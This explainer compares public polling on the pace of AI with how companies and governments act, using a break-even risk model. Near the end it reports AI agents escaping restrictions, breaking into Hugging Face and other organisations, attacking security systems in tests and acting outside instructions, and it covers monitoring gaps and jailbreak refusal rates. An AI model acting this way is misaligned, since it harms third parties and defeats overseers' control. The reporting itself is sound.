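# The gap between the public and decision-makers in how much risk from fast AI development they accept

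## What it means to accept more or less risk from AI

Most Americans who answer polls about artificial intelligence (AI) want companies to develop it more slowly, but the companies that build it and the governments that could restrain them have mostly pressed on. In 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and the writer of the newsletter *Import AI*, commented on an early poll in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. He wrote, in a passage that Vox quoted, that the results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". He took the figures to mean that ordinary people were much more cautious about the technology and more likely to want precautions before developers went ahead.

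The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, between July 18 and 21, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Some 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited, and about three in four, Democrats and Republicans alike, thought that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Axios' *Exclusive poll* was the first press report of the results. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* announced that the institute would advocate a cautious approach, and AI Impacts, a research group that has compared surveys on the subject, describes it as a pro-caution advocacy organisation. The institute's later polling also found support for caution. In its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), majorities of likely voters in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

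YouGov interviewed voters but did not separately sample executives or officials, so Clark's comparison needed another source for elite views. In 2023, there were many public statements to draw on. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the *Atlantic* that people in liberal democracies should cheer on his company rather than authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft had argued that slowing down would let China race ahead.

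"Elite" is also a loose word. A guest of the podcast host Robert Wiblin used it for the insiders, industry leaders and policymakers who conduct most of the debate about AI, and contrasted them with a general public of whom about half have no college degree. A narrower comparison matters for the pace of AI, meaning how fast companies develop and release more capable systems. It is between the public, meaning the adults or voters whom pollsters sample, and the decision-makers who set the pace. These are the heads and main owners of AI companies, and heads of government with their senior officials. Ordinary researchers and employees belong to neither group, since they know more than the public but decide less than their employers. Decision-makers also disagree with each other. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace and the White House refused.

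### The break-even rule

People who worry about advanced AI often give a catastrophe probability, their estimate of the chance that it kills or permanently disempowers humanity. This is informally called "p(doom)". Two people with the same estimate can still disagree about what to do, because one would accept a risk that the other would not. A person's risk tolerance is the highest catastrophe probability they would accept in return for the benefits they expect.

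A short calculation makes this exact. Suppose that someone has to choose between launching an advanced AI system and doing without it. If the launch succeeds, they gain an amount G compared with doing without. If it ends in catastrophe, they lose an amount L. With p as the catastrophe probability, the expected change from launching is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and launching is worthwhile for that person when the result is above zero. This happens when G is larger than p × (G + L), or, put differently, when

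p < G / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the person's risk tolerance. G and L stand for how much the outcomes matter to the person, not sums of money (a second billion dollars may add very little to G). Only the ratio between them counts, so doubling both does not change the risk tolerance. The calculation therefore does not need a scale for comparing one person's welfare with another's, which is useful because there is no agreed scale.

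Anna and Ben agree that the probability of catastrophe is 20%. Compared with her present life, Anna values success as a gain of 1 and catastrophe as a loss of 9. The highest probability of catastrophe she will accept is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and she refuses. Ben also counts catastrophe as a loss of 9 compared with his present life, but he values success as a gain of 5. His limit is 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%, so he goes ahead. Ben may be older and hope for a cure for ageing, he may own part of the company, or he may think that a much richer world would be a much better one. This is an evaluative disagreement, meaning a disagreement about how good or bad the outcomes are, and it can remain even when both sides agree on all the facts, including what AI will do.

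Carl has the same gain, loss and 10% limit as Anna. He thinks the probability of catastrophe is 5%, so he goes ahead too. His disagreement with Anna is factual, meaning it is about what is or will be the case.

| | Gain G | Loss L | Risk tolerance | Estimated probability | Expected change | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 9 | 10% | 20% | −1.0 | refuses |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | 36% | 20% | +2.2 | goes ahead |
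| Carl | 1 | 9 | 10% | 5% | +0.5 | goes ahead |

Ben and Carl both choose to launch, so their choices alone don't show how they differ. If new evidence persuaded Carl to accept Anna's probability estimate of 20%, he would refuse to launch, as she does, whereas Ben already accepts that estimate and launches anyway. Anna and Ben would make the same choice only if their shared estimate fell below 10%, where both would launch, or rose above 36%, where both would refuse.

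### How far apart facts and values can put people

Both sorts of disagreement occur in the debate, and both can be very large. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero. Estimates this far apart could lead people to disagree about whether to go ahead even if they shared the same values. At 99%, a person would go ahead only if they considered the benefit of success more than 99 times as great as the harm of catastrophe.

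Other disputes look more like the one between Anna and Ben. In *Import AI 337*, Clark (2023) described people who see the same basic information but have radically different views of what is important and what should be done. He also asked how much permission AI developers need from society before they change it irrevocably, a question that even an accurate estimate of p would not answer.

G also depends on both facts and values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and 1,400 years with it, which makes G 1,360 years, L 40 years and the break-even limit 97%. The limit falls if a reader doubts that AI would extend lives that much, which is a factual objection, or that the nine-hundredth year of a life is worth as much as the fiftieth, which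 is an objection about values.

L depends on whose losses a person counts. Bostrom's calculation takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born has a far larger L, and therefore a lower limit unless the gains to those generations grow in proportion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI should meet a much stricter safety standard than spaceflight because it endangers the whole human species rather than a small crew. Its example is *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked estimated it at nearer 1 in 100. In the terms used here, even a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that catastrophe would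 be 99,999 times as bad as success would be good.

Economists reach very different limits depending on how they think people value wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth from AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. The answer depends heavily on whether well-being has a ceiling. If life as it is now has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0, then L is 1. If no amount of wealth can raise the value of life above 1.25, then G is at most 0.25 and the limit is at most 20%, however fast the economy grows. Without a ceiling, G can grow until almost any risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner find that, under what they regard as realistic risk aversion, a planner who cannot eliminate the risk of extinction may prefer to forgo the technology. Only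 unbounded well-being overturns this result, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a limit between these, suggesting that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, although it treats any such number as very speculative. The limits on acceptable risk thus range from close to zero to 97%, and they differ only because of G and L.

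### What people say and what they do

Nobody can observe a person's risk tolerance directly. Some of the evidence comes from stated preferences, which are what people say they want, for instance in a poll. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, most Americans said that developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Just under one in ten wanted development to follow normal business processes or to go as fast as possible. The rest of the evidence comes from revealed preferences, which are what people's actions suggest they want. If a company keeps training larger models, an observer may conclude that its leaders find the risk worth taking.

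Clark compared only opinions. Polls are harder to compare with what companies and governments have done, because polls measure the public's stated preferences, while actions are evidence of decision-makers' revealed preferences.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects what company heads have said about the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both continued to build, which indicates how they weigh G against L. If Amodei's estimate is taken at face value, going ahead makes sense only for someone whose G is more than a ninth of L at 10%, or more than a third of L at 25%. However, his words could cover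 disasters short of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which would make his L smaller than the one in the calculation above.

A deeper difficulty is that the calculation assumes a choice between launching the system and doing without it. Company heads may not believe they have this choice. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence even without him. If he is right, and the probability of catastrophe is 25% whether or not xAI takes part, then his joining adds no danger, and he could join even if the most risk he would accept were 10%, or 1%. We could infer from his conduct what he expects of his rivals, but very little about how much risk he accepts. Similarly, a voter who wants AI slowed down can use a chatbot every day without contradiction, because one person's giving it up would not slow AI development.

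Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, which depend on how the question is worded. Among the polls that AI Impacts lists, 49% of respondents supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, while 80% strongly or somewhat supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Pollsters also rarely ask about risk tolerance. A person who tells YouGov that AI should slow down may have a high estimate of p, a low limit, or a worry about jobs that has nothing to do with catastrophe. The three in four who thought that AI "could" eventually threaten humanity gave no probability. People with a high risk tolerance may also want a delay. Someone who would accept a 20% risk rather than live without advanced AI forever might still gladly wait five years if waiting cut the risk to 10%.

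It is fairer to compare what each side says, and their statements are closer than Clark's remark suggests. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent scientists and other AI figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the poll that Clark read two months later, 70% of voters agreed with nearly the same sentence. But agreement that a risk deserves priority doesn't show how much of it people would accept, and the two sides differ more when what the public asks for is compared with what companies and governments do.

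### Four accounts of the gap

Four explanations of that contrast recur, and more than one may be true of the same person. The one most favourable to decision-makers is that fast development benefits everyone now alive, because the gains in health and length of life are large enough to justify even a high probability of catastrophe. A less flattering one is that leaders have more to gain than the public, since wealth, national prestige and a place in history raise their G, while they share the loss with everyone else. A third is that leaders would rather slow down but don't, because each expects rivals to carry on regardless. The fourth is that the two sides mainly disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how much good AI will do, as Anna and Carl do.

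## What polls find about the pace people want

In four national polls during 2026, between 63% and 71% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23 and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

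The other two polls are by YouGov for the *Economist*. In the first, from May 9 to 11, 71% thought AI was moving too fast. In the second, from May 29 to June 1, 65% thought so, 22% thought the pace was about right, and 1% thought it was too slow. YouGov calls the two questions similar, not identical, and opinion is unlikely to have moved six points in three weeks, so differences of a few points between polls mean little.

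Whether respondents could answer "not sure" may matter more. Pew's respondents had that option, whereas 99% of AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave a view, 75% of Pew's respondents and 65% of AP-NORC's thought AI was moving too fast. Opinion may have softened between February and September, or people without a firm view may choose "about right" when they can't answer "not sure". Even counting those who were unsure, a clear majority in each poll thinks AI is moving too fast, and hardly anyone wants it to move faster.

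Pew has a longer series on a related question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's public release. It has barely changed since. In June 2026 it was again 52%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Americans have wanted slower AI development for about as long. In 2024, TIME cited earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to accelerate it.

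But expectations of harm have kept rising. In April 2025, 44% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, found that 55% thought so in March 2026.

### Who wants AI slower

Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought so. Labow reports that the figures in AP-NORC's September poll were 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown by then, so some Republicans may have moved towards his position. Differences in the pollsters' methods could also explain part of the change.

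Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found in June that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the *Economist*'s early May poll, people aged 65 and over were also the most likely to think AI was advancing too quickly, at 79%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried than those aged 60 or older. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

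Recruitment may partly explain why polls disagree about which age group is more cautious. The AI Policy Institute and YouGov question people who have signed up for online panels, while AP-NORC and Pew draw their panels at random from the population. Fox News, which picks names at random from a list of registered voters, also found the under-30s more cautious than the over-65s. The pollsters asked different questions, though, and another YouGov poll, for CBS News in September, found little relation between age and views of AI. These differences make it unsafe to attribute the demand for caution to either the old or the young.

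Income is of more interest here, because decision-makers are rich. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 16% of people in households earning more than $200,000 a year were very excited about AI, compared with 4% of those in households earning less than $50,000. Yet 76% of the richer group were very or somewhat concerned, almost the same as the 79% in the poorer one. Money goes with more enthusiasm in these figures, but not with much less worry. (A household on $250,000 is of course a long way from the owner of an AI company.)

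Americans also seem more worried about AI than people in much of the rest of the world. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's comparison. The comparison measures how people feel about AI, and those who are less worried may still want it to develop more slowly. But a global catastrophe would also harm people in those countries, and American majorities cannot speak for them.

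### How the wording moves the answer

People who say that AI is moving too fast have not said what they would give up to slow it. Some pollsters included a tradeoff in the question and found larger majorities for caution. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The majority included 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

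The Axios Harris poll of the same year asked about companies instead of government. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% prefer companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs come later, while 23% want them to work quickly and accept some mistakes. The slower approach was preferred by 91% of baby boomers, 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted between December 12 and 15, 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

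| Choice put to respondents | Poll | First option | Second option | Neither or unsure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly / too slowly | Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 2% | 35% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| AI is advancing too quickly / too slowly | *Economist*, May–June 2026 | 65% | 1% | 34% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast / too slow | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 8% | 28% | Los Angeles Times |
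| Slowly and right / quickly, with mistakes | Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | 23% | – | Axios |
| Careful, to manage risks / rapid, to stay ahead of China | Fox News, December 2025 | about 80% | about 20% | – | Balara |
| Keep safety rules even if slower / develop as quickly as possible | Gallup, 2025 | 80% | 9% | 11% | Vigers and Lall |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI / no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | 17% | 20% | AI Policy Institute |
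| Temporary ban on more powerful AI / mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% | 66% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |

The difference between about 64% and about 80% could come from the answer options, without anyone changing their mind. The Axios Harris and Fox News questions have no option for people who are content with the present pace, so those people have to take a side. In Pew's poll, 35% thought the pace was about right or were unsure. If half of them leaned towards caution when pressed, the total would be roughly 80%.

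The options are also not equally attractive, since few people will say that they favour mistakes. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests that the rules already exist. It also bundled AI safety with data security, so a respondent worried only about stolen personal data would have chosen the same answer as one who feared extinction. Gallup measured how many people would accept slower AI for the sake of rules, and that group is bound to be larger than the group that wants slower AI for its own sake. Quinnipiac's question on pace measured surprise, not the pace people want. Some 51% said that AI was moving faster than they had expected, but some of those people may have been pleased.

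The last two rows of the table come from the same 1,007 likely voters, whom the AI Policy Institute surveyed online on June 10 and 11, 2026. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, but 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The institute interprets the higher figure as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

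The institute campaigns for caution, and the wording of its questions favors that position. The option for standards named the dangers they would address, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the option for no regulation placed responsibility for illegal activity on users. But Gallup found an 80% majority when it polled with a partner whose main concern is American competitiveness, so wording chosen by an advocate of caution cannot explain the whole majority.

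According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 U.S. adults YouGov polled for the network between September 16 and 18, 2026, wanted AI development to slow down, and hardly any wanted it to end completely. Respondents expected AI to help with medical treatments and everyday tasks but, on balance, to create more problems than it solved. Across these polls, slower development under binding rules thus has the most support.

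### Slower, and still ahead of China

Most people in the CBS News poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A country can slow down and stay ahead of a rival only if its lead is large enough or the rival slows down too. Few Americans think the United States has a comfortable lead. In Gallup's survey, 12% thought it was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 34% thought it was keeping pace, 22% thought it was falling behind and the rest were unsure.

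Many people want both American leadership in AI and safety rules. Vigers and Lall report that 79% of adults considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. At least 59% must therefore hold both views. Some of them may hope that other countries will slow down too. Others have probably never weighed one goal against the other, because the survey asked about them separately.

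When pollsters make people choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, large majorities choose care. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten chose careful development over staying ahead of China. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, from June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to being the first country with extremely powerful AI, TIME reported. AP-NORC instead asked people to rate priorities one at a time, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, with Republicans more likely to say so than Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times.

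An official who opposes a slowdown could fairly object that none of these questions includes the choice as he sees it. Fox News and the AI Policy Institute offered a lead over rivals as a reason to hurry. They did not ask people to suppose that caution would give China the lead, or specify how long China would keep it and what it would do with it. Support for caution might be lower if they had. But a voter who doubts that slower development would let China win disagrees with that official about the facts, and the polls don't show how many of the eight in ten have that doubt.

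### How much risk people would accept

None of the questions so far measures how much risk people would accept. To measure that, a pollster would have to describe the benefits, state a probability of catastrophe, and vary that probability until respondents switched from accepting the risk to refusing it. In the closest example from these surveys, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. About 82% agreed and 8% disagreed.

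The word "demonstrate" sets no numerical limit on risk, so people who agree with the statement may still accept some. One voter might accept a 5% chance of failure as adequate control, while another might insist on one in a million. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to produce large majorities, because agreeing with a sensible-sounding statement is easier than choosing between two. The institute's three agree-or-disagree items drew majorities of 82% to 86%, while its eight other questions on federal oversight, most of them forced choices, drew 59% to 78%.

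YouGov came closer to asking about the probability itself. In the poll that ended on June 1, it asked people whether they agreed with a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Some 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Even if that 65% includes everyone who agreed with the claim, it leaves 43% of Americans who want slower development without accepting that superintelligence would kill everyone.

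These people may still think the danger is substantial. Yudkowsky's claim is about certainty, so someone who puts the probability at 20% should disagree with it. They would also refuse to launch if, like Anna in the earlier example, they would accept at most 10%.

The polls provide more evidence on the other half of the calculation, and show that people expect little gain if things go well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% a negative one. In Pew's June survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. In the *Economist*'s early May poll, as reported by Tech Newsday, 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone.

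People who expect little gain from AI have a lower limit, even if they have no special fear of catastrophe. If Anna expected only a tenth of the gain, her limit would fall from 10% to about 1%. If she thought AI would leave society worse off even without a catastrophe, her G would be negative, and she wouldn't find a launch worthwhile however small the probability of catastrophe. Many of the 40% in Pew's survey may be in this position, though some may have had a catastrophe in mind when they predicted a negative effect. Much of the public's caution could therefore come from doubts about the benefits, and reassuring people about extinction would do little to reduce that part.

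Health is the main exception. Quinnipiac's respondents split 45% to 43% on whether AI would do more harm than good in health care, but they expected more harm in education by 64% to 27%. The case for fast development relies heavily on medicine, the benefit that the public doubts least.

### How strongly people hold these views

The congressional elections of November 3, 2026 let pollsters test a common reply to the polls, that people have opinions about AI but don't care much about them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, which house the computers that run AI, crucial to their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major factor. But *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which compares the surveys of voters, describes the question as covering AI and data centres together.

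Other news organisations published similar figures. About one in four voters in the Associated Press's poll called AI data centres crucial, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters. Some of the published figures may come from the same interviews, because the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations at once, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

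The NBC News poll let voters call any number of issues crucial or major. In that poll, 90% gave one of those two answers for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living, compared with 56% for AI and data centres. Surveys that allowed only one answer produced very different results. The economy came first and the state of democracy second in the exit poll results that CBS News (2026) published. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his firm's post-election survey, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote.

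The polling firm TrueDot tested how much of the apparent interest comes from the way the question is asked. On October 29 it surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half how much the candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked the follow-up only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. Lundry says many people will say an issue mattered somewhat if asked how much it mattered, but will say it didn't matter if given that option first. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but because the split was random, chance and wording are the only likely reasons for the 24-point difference. The experiment does not show which number is right.

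Few Americans vote based on AI policy, which helps explain why a politician can ignore a large majority on the subject without losing office. But this is poor evidence about what the majority wants, since someone can worry more about grocery prices without wanting faster AI. Even if most concern about AI is weak, strong concern is more common than strong enthusiasm. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 38% were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited about it.

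Critics can also object that respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion. The questions from Gallup and Axios Harris only partly answer this objection, because accepting slower breakthroughs in a survey is not a real loss. Votes on local measures are a better test. On election day, voters in ten states decided 47 measures on data centres, and by Lundry's count the side that wanted to restrict the centres won 46, with a median of about 77% of the vote. These voters gave something up, since in earlier CBS News polling more people had expected data centres to be good for local tax revenue than bad for it.

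But the local votes were about data centres in the voters' own neighbourhoods. Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres at three distances. They split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed one in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. Someone who objects to the pace of AI has as much reason to oppose a distant data centre as a nearby one, so most of this difference must come from concern about local effects. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, named by 23%, while 15% named harms from AI. The local votes show that people will give something up to keep data centres away, but they are weak evidence that people would do the same to slow AI down.

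### Using AI while wanting it slower

Many people who say AI is moving too fast also use it. About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, and 24% use them every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The share using chatbots was 33% in 2024, but Pew changed the wording of its question in between. Fox News found that 48% of voters used AI at least once a month. Someone who judges preferences by behaviour rather than by survey answers might conclude that the public likes AI more than it admits.

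Concern about AI has not fallen as use has spread, which suggests that using AI doesn't mean approving of it. Pew's measure of concern was 51% in the summer of 2024 and 52% in June 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in less than a year, while the share who expected more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points. Familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people. Half of those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

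Vigers and Lall, however, found that 46% of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. People who favoured the fastest development also trusted it more than people who favoured rules. Experience may build trust, or trusting people may be quicker to try new tools, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Someone can have good reason to keep using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. Using a chatbot involves judging a product that exists, while a question about pace concerns what companies will build next and how soon. Users also tend to see the benefits as their own and the harms as everyone's. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% that they hurt it, yet those expecting harm to society outnumbered those expecting good by more than two to one. YouGov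 found the same split between private and public effects. In its poll, 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, but only 17% expected mostly positive effects on the economy, while 41% expected mostly negative ones.

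## What companies and governments have done

In 2026, while pollsters were recording these majorities for caution, the largest technology companies spent record sums on AI, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. Both are evidence of how much risk decision-makers accept, but they are not equally good evidence. An act shows someone's risk tolerance only if they had to give up speed for safety, or safety for speed. A safety measure that delays nothing shows very little, because even people with a high risk tolerance prefer less danger if they lose no speed.

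### Spending on data centres and chips

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend up to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, according to company reports compiled in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now includes xAI, expects to spend up to $88 billion more. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total for the first four companies is nearly three times what it was two years ago.

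The companies also raised their plans during the year, as the forecasts collected by Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, show.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
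| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These figures show no sign that worries about safety held spending back. Microsoft was the only company to lower its plan between July and October, cutting it by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

The spending speeds up development, since developers need computing power to train and run more capable models. But it is weak evidence of how much risk the leaders accept. An executive who put the probability of catastrophe at zero would spend just as much as one who put it at 20% and went ahead anyway. Some of the new capacity will also run safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

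Pressure to spend less comes mainly from investors. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, only Microsoft took in more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on buildings and equipment. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a November Bank of America survey in which 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one of the biggest builders of data centres to announce a cut within six months. Such a cut may slow AI development even if no decision-maker has become more cautious.

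### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI most recently paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

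The company announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

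OpenAI also called off the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that the model would act outside its instructions. The company put safety ahead of speed, giving up a product it had planned to sell within weeks.

The first pause came in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls, but the company did not restart its largest planned training run until August 28. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

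OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work on any system that it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it presented its two-week pause in August as acting on that promise. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). If he is right, two weeks is a noticeable part of the time between generations.

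It is still hard to tell from the pauses how much OpenAI's leaders worry about catastrophe. Agents that break into other organisations' computers expose a company to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A leader who gave no thought to human extinction might have paused for those reasons alone. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, described what OpenAI announced in August as "safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. She also questioned how well companies' own promises can protect people if no government supervises them. Her description seems too harsh for a measure that delayed the company's own models, but her question about oversight applies to both pauses, because OpenAI decided when each would begin and end.

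### The release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, after giving it the highest danger rating for cyberattacks in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out this "Critical" level, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it on September 1. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating.

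The framework allows the release of such a model once stronger safeguards are in place, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

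OpenAI delayed the release by several weeks and withheld part of the product for safety, but it accepted some remaining risk to sell the rest sooner. About one in twelve of the attempts to trick Astra still got past the model's own refusals, though separate monitoring systems might have stopped them. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it didn't say what probability of harm would have been too high, so nobody can calculate its risk tolerance from that conclusion.

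OpenAI could have helped the people who repair security flaws by giving Astra to them alone. The company calls support for these defenders a central part of its approach, and it could argue that withholding a model that finds flaws would have been dangerous too. That argument supports giving defenders access, but the general release is easier to explain by Astra's many other uses and the income from them.

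### Anthropic's change of policy

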